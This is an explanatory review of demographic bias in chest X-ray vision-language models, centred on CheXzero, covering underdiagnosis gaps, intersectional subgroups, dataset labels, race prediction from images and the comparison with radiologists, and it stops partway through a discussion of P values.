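# Demographic prediction from chest X-rays by vision-language models, and the intersectional bias that expert review does not reveal

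## Chest X-rays, vision-language models and the measures of unequal error

A chest X-ray shows the heart, lungs and ribs, and doctors order it more often than any other imaging examination. Vision-language models for chest X-rays are AI models that learn from the images and the reports radiologists write about them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. It detected disease about as accurately overall as radiologists did, but its rate of missed disease varied more between patient groups than theirs did, especially for combined groups such as Black women. A simple classifier using the model's internal representation of an X-ray also predicted a patient's age and race more accurately than radiologists did from the image.

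Three claims need separate evidence: that a model can predict a patient's demographics from an X-ray, that its errors are unequal between groups, and that experts would fail to notice this inequality. A model could predict sex perfectly and still miss disease equally often in men and women. It could also miss disease more often in one group only because that group's X-rays are of poorer quality.

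The claim that expert review does not reveal the bias has the least direct support. Yang and colleagues used radiologists' existing diagnoses as a benchmark for CheXzero's, and asked three radiologists to judge the sex, age and race of the patients in 480 X-rays. They did not ask any radiologist to look for bias in the model, so the claim that experts would miss it is an inference. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* makes this inference about medical images in general, arguing that people cannot see race in a scan and so cannot recognize a discriminatory system "just by looking at those images". The argument is plausible for someone who sees one image at a time, but it does not apply to someone who has a table of the model's errors by group.

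### How CheXzero works

Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, built CheXzero to avoid the expensive step of having experts label thousands of images disease by disease. They used existing hospital records from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of 377,110 X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with the reports that radiologists wrote during routine care (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*).

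CheXzero consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so the model can compare them by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

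Training uses batches of 64 X-rays and their 64 reports, so each batch has 64 correct pairings and 4,032 incorrect ones. The procedure adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of correct pairings and lower that of incorrect ones. Tiu and colleagues used only the "impression" of each report, the radiologist's short summary, and started from the weights of CLIP, an OpenAI model already trained to match everyday images with text. The procedure never uses a list of which patients had pneumonia. A report that mentions pneumonia fits some X-rays better than others, and the embeddings come to reflect that difference.

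Diagnosis then works by zero-shot classification, which means detecting a finding from a written description, with no labeled examples of it. To test for pneumonia, Yang and colleagues compared each X-ray with two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". Write *a* for the image's match with the positive sentence and *b* for its match with the negative one. The model's score for pneumonia is

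score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

which is 0.5 when the two sentences match equally well and about 0.73 when *a* exceeds *b* by one. The same recipe works for any finding that someone can put into words. That is why researchers can test CheXzero on conditions that nobody had in mind when they trained it.

In the last step, the model calls an image positive if its score is at or above a threshold that the researchers choose. Nothing in the training makes 0.5 the right threshold, so they have to set it using a separate set of labeled images, which Tiu and colleagues list as a limitation. They used 200 X-ray studies labeled by radiologists to tune the training settings, to pick the ten best saved versions of the model, whose scores they average, and to set a threshold for each disease. CheXzero's yes-or-no answers therefore depend on some disease labels, even though its weights were trained without them.

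An embedding can also hold information that has nothing to do with disease. Researchers test for this with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect its embeddings for many X-rays, and train a simple classifier on them to predict, say, sex. If the probe succeeds on new images, the embedding encodes sex, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. The pneumonia score reflects only how much closer the image's embedding is to one sentence than to the other, which is measured along a single direction in a space of many dimensions. Information about sex shifts the diagnosis if it lies along that direction but not if it lies at right angles to it, and the probe's success does not show which is the case.

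### The case for training without labels

Most chest X-ray models before CheXzero learned from labels that were usually produced in two steps. A radiologist wrote a report, and a program then converted the text into positives and negatives for a fixed set of findings. Either step can introduce bias. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, warned that the conversion programs "could potentially be a large source of bias", since language-processing tools had shown bias elsewhere and nobody had checked how well these programs worked for different groups of patients. A model that learns from the reports themselves skips the conversion, which is why Yang and colleagues write that such models have, in theory, less potential to inherit human labeling biases.

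The argument is incomplete because the model still learns from radiologists' reports. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, their reports mention it less often, and a model that learns to match X-rays with reports will learn the omission too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which doctors underdiagnose more often in Black patients than in non-Hispanic white patients. Johnson and colleagues note that the Boston radiologists could read a short summary of the patient's condition and display the patient's demographics over the image. This information could have influenced their reports.

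Training a model to match X-rays to reports also rewards it for using any feature that helps with the matching, whether or not that feature is a sign of disease. Tiu and colleagues trained a second version of their model on full reports and tested it with the prompts "the patient's sex is male" and "the patient's sex is female". Although it had not been trained to predict sex, it ranked the patients by sex with an AUC of 0.936 (1 is perfect).

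### AUC, missed cases and false alarms

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. CheXzero reached 0.932 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the tests by Tiu and colleagues, so in about 93 of 100 random pairs the X-ray with the effusion received the higher score. AUC measures only this ranking, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but whether a model misses a patient also depends on the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different rates of missed disease if one group's scores are lower overall and the same threshold applies to both.

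Two error rates describe what happens at the threshold:

- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of cases with a finding that the model calls negative: FNR = missed cases / all cases with the finding.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of cases without the finding that the model calls positive: FPR = false alarms / all cases without the finding.

The table below applies them to an invented example in which a model looks for pleural effusion in two groups of 1,000 patients.

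| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an effusion | 200 | 100 |
| – called positive | 160 | 70 |
| – called negative (missed) | 40 | 30 |
| Patients without an effusion | 800 | 900 |
| – called positive (false alarm) | 120 | 90 |
| – called negative | 680 | 810 |
| **FNR** | **20%** | **30%** |
| **FPR** | **15%** | **10%** |
| Share of all calls that are correct | 84% | 88% |

The model makes a larger share of correct calls for group B, yet a patient in group B who has an effusion is 50% more likely to go home without a diagnosis than one in the other group. Underdiagnosis means calling a sick patient healthy, and the underdiagnosis gap is the difference in its rate between two groups, here 10 percentage points. Group B also has fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues use this combination of more misses and fewer false alarms as a diagnostic. If a model only read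 one group's X-rays less accurately, both error rates should rise. When misses rise but false alarms fall, the model leans toward calling that group healthy.

Yang et al. and Seyyed-Kalantari et al. both focus on underdiagnosis because hospitals might use such a model for triage, in which software sorts patients before a doctor sees them. A patient whom the software wrongly marks as healthy waits longer. A false alarm at least brings the patient to a clinician, who can correct the mistake.

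Chest X-ray datasets include the label "no finding" for X-rays on which the radiologist reported no abnormality. A positive call for this label means that the patient is healthy, so a sick patient whom the model calls healthy is a false positive. Suppose that effusion were the only abnormality among the patients in the table, and that the model called "no finding" whenever it did not call an effusion. The 30 missed patients in group B would then be false positives among 100 sick patients, and the group's FPR for "no finding" would be 30%, the same as its FNR for effusion. Studies of underdiagnosis therefore report the FNR for a disease and the FPR for "no finding".

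The same table favors group B if we instead measure how many of the patients the model clears are ill. Of the 720 patients cleared in group A, 40 have an effusion, or 5.6%. In group B it is 30 of 840, or 3.6%. A negative result is more trustworthy in group B because fewer people there are ill to begin with. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. The chance of being ill after a "no finding" call tended to be lower for women than for men and for younger than for older patients, unlike the underdiagnosis rate. Where disease is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect model can equalize the FNR, the FPR and the chance of being ill after a negative result all at once. Calling a model fair or unfair therefore involves choosing among these measures. Underdiagnosis is a defensible choice for triage, since it measures how often sick patients are missed.

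All these rates shift with the threshold. Yang and colleagues set theirs by Youden's J, which is

J = (1 − FNR) + (1 − FPR) − 1 = 1 − FNR − FPR

J is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The researchers use the threshold that gives the highest J on a validation set. For the two groups in the table combined, the FNR is 23.3% and the FPR is 12.4%, so J is about 0.64. The formula weights the two error rates equally, although Yang and colleagues argue that missing disease is worse than raising a false alarm. A hospital that shared their view might set a lower threshold, miss fewer patients in every group, and find gaps of a different size. Other studies chose thresholds that maximized different measures. Tiu and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the agreement between the model's predictions and the truth. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the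 F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). Gaps from studies that set thresholds differently are therefore not directly comparable.

### Intersectional subgroups

An intersectional subgroup combines two or more attributes, such as Black women or women over 80. An audit that checks sex and race separately can overlook a large problem in such a group. Suppose 1,000 patients all have the same disease: 440 white men, 360 white women, 160 Black men and 40 Black women. The model misses the disease in 50% of the Black women and 20% of each of the other groups.

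The model's miss rate is 30 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men, but counting by sex or race alone shows much smaller gaps, which an auditor might accept. By sex, the model misses 92 of 400 women (23%) and 120 of 600 men (20%), a gap of 3 points. By race, it misses 52 of 200 Black patients (26%) and 160 of 800 white patients (20%), a gap of 6 points. These gaps are smaller because Black women make up only a tenth of the women and a fifth of the Black patients, so the other patients' lower miss rate dilutes theirs.

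The small size of these groups hides the problem and also makes it hard to measure. With 20 misses among 40 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 35% to 65%. Each added attribute makes the groups smaller. The 2025 study's two sexes, five age bands and four racial groups produce 40 combinations. In their own work, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out subgroups with 15 or fewer members as too small to study reliably.

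### The five datasets and their labels

Measuring an error rate also requires a true answer to compare with the model's prediction. In most of the chest X-ray datasets in this field, a program extracted that answer from a radiology report. Yang and colleagues used five public datasets.

| Dataset | Hospitals and years | Images | Origin of the disease labels | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
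| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | Programs applied to reports | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | Program applied to reports; radiologists for the test set | Yes |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | Programs applied to reports | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain, 2009–2017 | 160,868 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest | No |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi, 2018–2020 | 18,000 | Radiologists reading the images | No |

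*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a labeling program whose rules shaped much of the field. The program searches the impression section of a radiology report for phrases that name any of a fixed list of observations, uses grammar to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label per observation. It assigns "no finding" when it has marked no disease as positive or uncertain, so a report that describes an abnormality in wording the program does not recognize can receive that label. For the test set of 500 studies, five radiologists, rather than the program, supplied the reference labels, and three others read the same studies as a human benchmark.

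MIMIC-CXR takes its labels from this program and a similar one. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, had a radiologist label 687 reports by hand as a check. The rules did well on most diseases, but the radiologist agreed with only 26 of the about 68 reports they marked "no finding", a precision of 0.382. The sample exaggerates the problem because only 30 of its reports were truly normal, whereas a third of the studies in the full training set carry the label. Still, many underdiagnosis rates depend on this label. A sick patient wrongly labeled "no finding" is left out of the calculation, and if that happens more often in one group, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

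Labels that accurately reflect a report may still not match the image. In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of extracting labels from reports with the judgment of radiologists. The best method reached an F1 score of 0.93 against radiologists who had read the reports, but no method exceeded 0.44 against radiologists who had looked only at the X-rays. They conclude that the reports may not contain everything needed to classify the images.

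In *ChestX-ray8*, the smaller forerunner of the NIH's ChestX-ray14, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) marked a report as normal if their software found no disease in it, but also if it found the concept "normal" or "normal size". The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that NIH institutes are studying, so its patients are an unusual sample.

To label the PadChest dataset, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) had physicians label 27,593 reports, then trained a neural network on those reports to label the rest. Yang and colleagues count the 39,053 images with physician labels among their gold-standard data, but the physicians labeled the text of the reports rather than the images.

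VinDr-CXR comes closest to an independent reference. In *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022), three radiologists separately labeled each training image without clinical information, and five agreed on the labels for each test image. The demographic data are weaker, because sex and age are known for only some of the patients. The 2025 study uses 5,323 of the 18,000 images and lists 1,298 of those patients as 18 or younger, although Nguyen and colleagues set out to keep only adult scans. Either their filter missed many children's scans or some of the recorded ages are wrong.

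MIMIC-CXR poses another problem for CheXzero, which was trained on it. The subgroup sizes that Yang and colleagues give for their main analysis of this dataset equal those of the whole collection, so the analysis appears to include images used to train the model. The other four datasets show how the model performs on images from hospitals outside its training data.

### Race as a recorded category

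Race in these datasets is a category in a patient's record, not a biological measurement, so a probe that predicts race from an X-ray is predicting that recorded category. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe race and ethnicity as partly social constructs with unclear boundaries, and note that the same person's answer may vary with age, social position or degree of assimilation.

The records are also incomplete. MIMIC-CXR does not include race, so researchers add it by linking patients to MIMIC-IV, a companion database of hospital records. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did this, race was missing for about 100,000 X-rays because the hospital data covered only patients admitted to intensive care. Their racial comparisons therefore cover a sicker population than the full dataset. CheXpert included only sex and age at the time, but Chambon and colleagues later released race, ethnicity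 and insurance type with the reports.

Yang and colleagues sort patients into Asian, Black, white and other. The "other" group makes up 20% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 28% in CheXpert, and includes people with little in common. Black patients account for 16% and 5%, respectively. The NIH, Spanish and Vietnamese data allow comparisons by sex and age, but every result about Black women in the 2025 study comes from patients at two American hospitals.

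## Reader studies: what models and radiologists can tell about a patient from an X-ray

Standard image-recognition networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can identify race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. On X-rays held back from training, the networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99. A program that receives only the image could therefore have a direct way to treat patients differently by race.

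A network could reach such a score by learning features specific to one hospital, for example by recognizing a scanner in a clinic that mostly serves Black patients. Gichoya and colleagues therefore tested each network on the two collections it had not trained on. The AUC stayed between 0.955 and 0.983 for Black patients and between 0.914 and 0.974 for Asian patients. Networks trained to tell Black from white patients on other types of images reached 0.96 on chest CT scans, about 0.91 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

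The claim about humans had much weaker support. The study's main text reports no experiment in which radiologists tried to guess race. It describes the task as "generally not understood to be possible for human experts" and calls the radiologists' belief widely held but tacit. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT and a coauthor of the study, later said more firmly in an MIT article that "radiologists cannot detect self-reported race from a chest X-ray". Yang and colleagues later tested this by showing X-rays to radiologists and asking them to guess the patients' race.

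### The search for the source of the signal

Gichoya and colleagues devoted most of their study to explaining how the networks predicted race. If a factor such as body size explains the predictions, it should predict race by itself, and the networks should do worse on images in which that factor is held constant. The table gives the AUCs for whichever of these two checks the researchers ran on each factor.

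| Suspected source | AUC from the factor alone | AUC from images with the factor removed or held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Body size (body-mass index) | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 ("no finding" X-rays only) |
| Bone density | – | 0.95–0.96 (brightest pixels clipped) |
| Breast density (mammograms) | 0.54 | – |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 | – |

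None of these factors comes close to explaining AUCs above 0.95, but the checks are cruder than they look in the table. Body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows how fat, muscle and bone are distributed, so body shape could carry more information than the index does. The researchers could not check whether traces of bone remained after they clipped the bright pixels. They also concede that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

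When they trained a network on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC for race was only 0.75, which fits their overall conclusion less well. Some of the drop may come from a smaller training set, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images. But the drop is large, and disease may contribute more to the prediction of race than the study's abstract suggests.

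The researchers also degraded the images to find out when networks could no longer predict race from them. One filter kept only broad areas of light and dark, and another kept only fine detail such as edges and texture. Networks trained on either version still predicted race well, even when the fine-detail filter left images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and at 4 × 4 pixels it was still better than chance. Noise and blurring lowered the AUC more, to between 0.74 and 0.80 for noise and between 0.64 and 0.72 for blurring.

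The demographic signal seems to be spread across the image, which makes it hard to crop or filter out. The team divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares, and in most cases a network that received a single square did almost as well as one that received the whole image. Predictions were better from images with the lungs cut out than from images of the lungs alone, and best from complete X-rays. When the team covered the regions that had most influenced a network's answer, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

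A picture of sixteen pixels contains little more than overall patterns of brightness. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), who include some of the same researchers, tested whether brightness alone was enough to predict race. They counted the pixels of each shade of gray from 1 to 255 in each X-ray and converted the counts to percentages. Two images with the same pixels in different places give the same 255 numbers, so the shapes of organs and bones are lost. The study used almost 300,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and three American medical centers. A model that combines many small decision trees separated Black patients from all others with a reported AUC of 0.77.

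That figure is the highest the study reports for predicting race from gray-value counts, but it may be an error. The results table pairs it with an accuracy of 68.5%. Only about a quarter of the X-rays came from Black patients, so a program that labeled no patient Black would be right about 75% of the time. The comparable models on the same images had accuracies of 75% to 77% and AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70, which suggests the two numbers may be swapped in the table.

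Pooling images from several hospitals adds another difficulty, because a model can learn something about race by recognizing the hospital from its typical gray levels, without detecting anything about the patient. This happens because hospitals process their images differently and Black patients made up a smaller share of MIMIC-CXR than of the other collections. Within single institutions, the best AUCs for telling Black from white patients ranged from about 0.62 in MIMIC-CXR to 0.74 at the University of Minnesota.

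Gray values carry some information about race, though part of it may reflect body build, which affects how much of the X-ray beam reaches the detector. But they do not account for most of the signal. On X-rays from a single model of scanner, a network that received only the gray-value counts reached an AUC of 0.65 for Black versus white patients, compared with 0.99 for one that received the full images. How technicians position patients and how software prepares the images may also contribute.

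### Three radiologists and 480 X-rays

Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists to label 480 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with the patient's sex, one of five age bands and one of four racial categories (Asian, Black, white or other). The set had equal numbers of X-rays from each sex, age band and racial group. The radiologists worked at the University of Washington, and each had more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. They labeled the images independently and received no other information about the patients. None had practiced the task or knew how many patients of each group to expect.

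To test the model, the researchers froze CheXzero and trained a linear probe on its embeddings. The table lists the probe's AUCs next to the article's statements about the radiologists.

| Group to identify | CheXzero with a linear probe (95% interval) | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | Relatively high |
| Patients aged 18 to 40 | 0.94 (0.93–0.94) | Much lower than for sex |
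| Black patients | 0.78 (0.77–0.78) | Marginally better than guessing |
| Black women | 0.83 (0.82–0.83) | Similar to race |

The right-hand column has no numbers because the article shows the radiologists' scores only as bars in a chart, and the text of the 2024 preprint by Yang and colleagues does not include them either. Readers can see the order of the results but cannot calculate how far apart the model's and the radiologists' scores were.

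The probe identified Black women better than Black patients in general, partly because the task is easier. More than half of the patients who are not Black women are men, and a probe that recognizes sex well can rule out most of them without any information about race.

The model's confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow. With 120 Black patients and 360 others, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.83 for an AUC of 0.78, about ten times as wide as the published interval. Either the model's figures come from many more X-rays than the radiologists labeled, or the published intervals understate the uncertainty. The methods section omits the number of labeled X-rays used to train the probe.

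### Whether the comparison is fair

The probe learned from X-rays labeled with the patients' sex, age and race, while the researchers deliberately gave the radiologists no training, to avoid influencing their answers. The experiment therefore compares a trained classifier with people attempting an unfamiliar task, and it does not show how well radiologists could do after a few hundred examples with feedback. Radiologists have had little reason to learn the skill on their own, since they normally find a patient's sex and age in the medical record.

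CheXzero can also make the prediction without labeled examples. Yang and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The patient's race is Black" and measured how well each X-ray matched them, as in zero-shot diagnosis. This test is closer than the probe to what an untrained reader does. Across the five datasets, the AUCs were lower than the probe's but still better than chance for most groups. The article again shows the values only in a chart, so the size of the drop is unclear. The headline figure of 0.78 for Black patients comes from the probe, a classifier trained on CheXzero's embeddings, so it overstates how well CheXzero makes the prediction without that training.

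Scoring also favored the model. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity (the share of Black patients whom the reader identifies as Black) against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. A probe gives every image a score and so produces a whole curve. A radiologist who gives one answer per image produces a single point. Joining that point to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives

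AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

where specificity is 1 − FPR, the share of other patients whom the reader does not label Black.

This treatment lowers the radiologists' AUC even if they extract as much from the image as the probe does. Suppose a radiologist's impressions of Black patients and of other patients follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and ranking the images by those impressions would give an AUC of 0.78. If the radiologist must answer yes or no, the best cut-off gives a sensitivity and a specificity of about 0.71 each, so the AUC drops to about 0.71. By the same calculation, a radiologist who scored 0.84 on sex would match the probe's 0.92.

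A cautious radiologist would score even lower. White patients account for 61% of the MIMIC-CXR images in the study, and a radiologist used to a similar mix might answer "white" when in doubt. In the example above, a reader who mislabeled only 10% of the non-Black patients as Black would identify about 42% of the Black patients and score 0.66. Such expectations are misleading here because the sample was balanced, which nobody told the radiologists. The age question could also mislead them, since it offered the band 0–18 although MIMIC-CXR has no patients of that age.

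These effects narrow the gap in race prediction but probably do not close it. A radiologist with as much information as the probe should score around 0.7, clearly above the near-chance performance that Yang and colleagues describe. The result for age is harder to interpret without the radiologists' numbers. The comparison relies on three radiologists from one department, and the researchers list this small number as a limitation.

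CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so it may already have processed some of the 480 images together with their reports. This would have given it another advantage over the radiologists, who had only the images.

### Other models and other probes

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tried to avoid that problem by using only the official test portion of MIMIC-CXR. They examined CheXzero and five other models that learn by matching medical images with text. They trained three kinds of classifier on each model's embeddings: a linear probe, a nearest-neighbor classifier (which labels an X-ray according to the most similar ones), and a small neural network. The table gives the mean AUCs in that order.

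| Model | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 / 0.71 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.55 / 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 / 0.62 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.45 / 0.54 / 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 / 0.56 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 / 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.62 / 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 / 0.65 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.53 / 0.69 |
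| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 / 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.55 / 0.80 |

How well race can be predicted from the embeddings depends on the classifier. An auditor who used only the nearest-neighbor method would conclude that most of these models barely encode race, but the small neural network detects it in all six. On BioViL's embeddings, the linear probe does worse than guessing (0.45), while the neural network reaches 0.70.

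The nearest-neighbor method fails because it compares whole embeddings, which can be similar when two patients have the same disease or were lying in the same position. If race makes only a small difference to each of the several hundred numbers in an embedding, these larger similarities hide it. A linear probe can add up many small differences if its training finds the right weights. Sourget and colleagues compared the average embeddings of Black and white patients and found small differences spread over many dimensions.

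The same property explains why two-dimensional plots of the embeddings don't show demographic groups. Researchers often make these plots with principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions along which the embeddings vary most. When Sourget and colleagues colored the points by sex, age or race, the groups were thoroughly mixed, even for MedImageInsight, whose embeddings let a linear probe predict sex with an AUC of 0.98. A plot without visible clusters is therefore not evidence that a model lacks demographic information.

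CheXzero's linear-probe AUC for race is 0.66 here, against the 0.78 that Yang and colleagues report for Black patients. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since 0.66 is an average over racial groups and the samples have different compositions. Images that CheXzero had already trained on could also have raised the 0.78. The linear probe in the later study may also have been weak. It predicted sex from CheXzero's embeddings with an AUC of only 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the neural network and 0.92 for the linear probe of Yang and colleagues. All these numbers are lower bounds on what the embeddings contain, because a better classifier could raise them.

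Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, report more recent figures from 15,000 CheXpert patients. They trained linear probes to predict race and sex from the embeddings of three frozen models. BiomedCLIP was trained on scientific images and their captions, DINOv2 on general images without text, and RAD-DINO on radiology images. For race, the AUCs averaged over the groups were 0.68 for BiomedCLIP, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.78 for RAD-DINO. For sex, they were 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00. Askari and Golnari treat the RAD-DINO results as an upper bound because its training data included CheXpert. The figures are not directly comparable with those for CheXzero because Askari and Golnari averaged the embeddings of all of a patient's X-rays and left out patients whose race was recorded as "other" or unknown.

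Askari and Golnari included DINOv2 as a general-purpose control, yet its embeddings predict race better than those of BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text. A model evidently does not need radiology reports, or any medical specialization, to encode race, since general image features capture some of the signal.

Still, probes on frozen models recover much less about race than the networks of Gichoya and colleagues, whose AUCs were above 0.9 even at hospitals outside the training data. Those researchers trained entire networks to predict race, whereas a probe can use only the information retained by a model built for another purpose. This difference may also explain why an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Gichoya and colleagues discuss, obtained an AUC of only 0.66 for race from 1,296 X-rays. Jabbour and colleagues retrained only the final layers of a network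 that had learned from other X-rays. This procedure is close to probing, and their result is in line with the later probe results.

### From encoding to diagnosis

Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in CheXzero's embeddings "might drive the underdiagnosis biases". Gichoya and colleagues go further, writing that models "appear to make use of this capability", although they acknowledge that their study established no new differences in performance by race. They link two findings, that models can predict race and that diagnostic models make unequal errors, without showing that one causes the other. Sourget and colleagues are more careful and do not conclude from their probe results that the models use these attributes as shortcuts.

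CXR-CLIP has the highest linear-probe AUC for race of the six models, 0.82, but its mean AUC for zero-shot detection of six conditions is 0.54, barely better than chance. Its embeddings evidently contain a good deal of information that the model does not use when it compares them with disease descriptions. If a model can leave so much medical information unused, it can leave demographic information unused too. Finding out whether a particular model does so requires an experiment that changes the demographic information and measures the effect on the diagnoses.

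A low probe score does not show that a model is unbiased either. The probe may have been too weak, as with BioViL, and a model that does not encode race can still make more errors for some groups than for others.

Successful probes show that withholding a patient's race from a model does not ensure that the model is blind to it. They also make it plausible that a model could use race as a shortcut, which is a good reason to compare its errors between groups. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such comparisons by race, sex and age, and ask that imaging datasets include self-reported race so that researchers can make them.

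The radiologists did poorly at identifying race, so a reviewer who sees only X-rays and the model's answers probably cannot tell which of the missed patients are Black. This conclusion does not extend to radiologists in a hospital, who can open the patient's record.

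## The comparison of missed disease between CheXzero and radiologists

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero's diagnoses with those of three radiologists on 666 X-rays from the CheXpert test set. The model's AUC was 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened shadow of the heart and the structures around it), 0.938 for pleural effusion and 0.919 for lung opacity (an area of lung that looks whiter than it should). The researchers plotted each radiologist as a point against the model's curve and judged the model's performance comparable or better.

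They then calculated the difference in FNR between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, between white and Black patients, and between white men and Black women. For all three findings, they report much larger gaps for the model than for the radiologists, especially between white men and Black women. The article shows the sizes of these gaps only in a bar chart. Its text gives P values but no percentages, so readers cannot tell from it how much larger the model's gaps were.

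An earlier test best supports the claim that CheXzero performs at expert level. On the same test set, Tiu and colleagues found an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.523 for the model and 0.530 for the radiologists across five conditions. By F1 score, the model did better than the radiologists on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and worse on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Of the three findings in the 2025 comparison, only pleural effusion was among those five conditions. For the other two, the claim depends on where three points lie relative to a curve.

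Enlarged cardiomediastinum and lung opacity are also umbrella categories that include more specific findings, such as cardiomegaly and edema. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit et al., 2021) compared labels from radiologists who looked at the images in the 500 test studies with labels from a radiologist who read only the reports. The image readers found an enlarged cardiomediastinum in 253 studies, and the report reader marked 223 of those as negative. Jain and colleagues suspect this happened because the report reader had instructions to mark only the most specific condition. A model that misses the umbrella category may still detect cardiomegaly, so a false negative for enlarged cardiomediastinum does not always mean a patient goes undiagnosed.

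### The number of Black women in the test set

The article's main text does not include the number of the 666 images that show Black women, but other figures for CheXpert allow an estimate. In the CheXpert sample of *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), 487 of 20,531 images (2.4%) show Black women. Black patients account for 5.4% of the CheXpert images in the same study, and women account for 49% of Black patients' scans in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022). Multiplying these shares gives a second estimate of 2.6%.

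If the test set has a similar mix, it contains 16 to 18 images of Black women. These images would come from about 12 or 13 women, because the full test set has 668 images of 500 patients, according to *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021). Only the women who have a given finding count toward the FNR for that finding. The table combines this estimate with the number of positive studies that Jain and colleagues give for each finding.

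| Finding | Positive studies among the 500 | Expected positive images of Black women | Change in their FNR from one more missed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 (51%) | 8–9 | 11–13 points |
| Lung opacity | 264 (53%) | 8–9 | 11–13 points |
| Pleural effusion | 104 (21%) | 3–4 | 25–33 points |

These numbers assume that Black women have each finding as often as other patients do. The true counts could easily be 50% lower or higher by chance alone. If the model missed the finding in four of eight images, a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 22% to 78%. If the radiologists missed it in an average of two of the same eight, the difference of 25 percentage points would come from two X-rays.

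The comparison by sex is more reliable. By the same reasoning, about 270 of the 666 images are of women, and about half of those show an enlarged cardiomediastinum.

### P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶

Yang and colleagues report very small P values for enlarged cardiomediastinum, as low as 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ for white men compared with Black women. A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. The researchers used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the numbers from two lists together and checks whether those from one list tend to rank higher.

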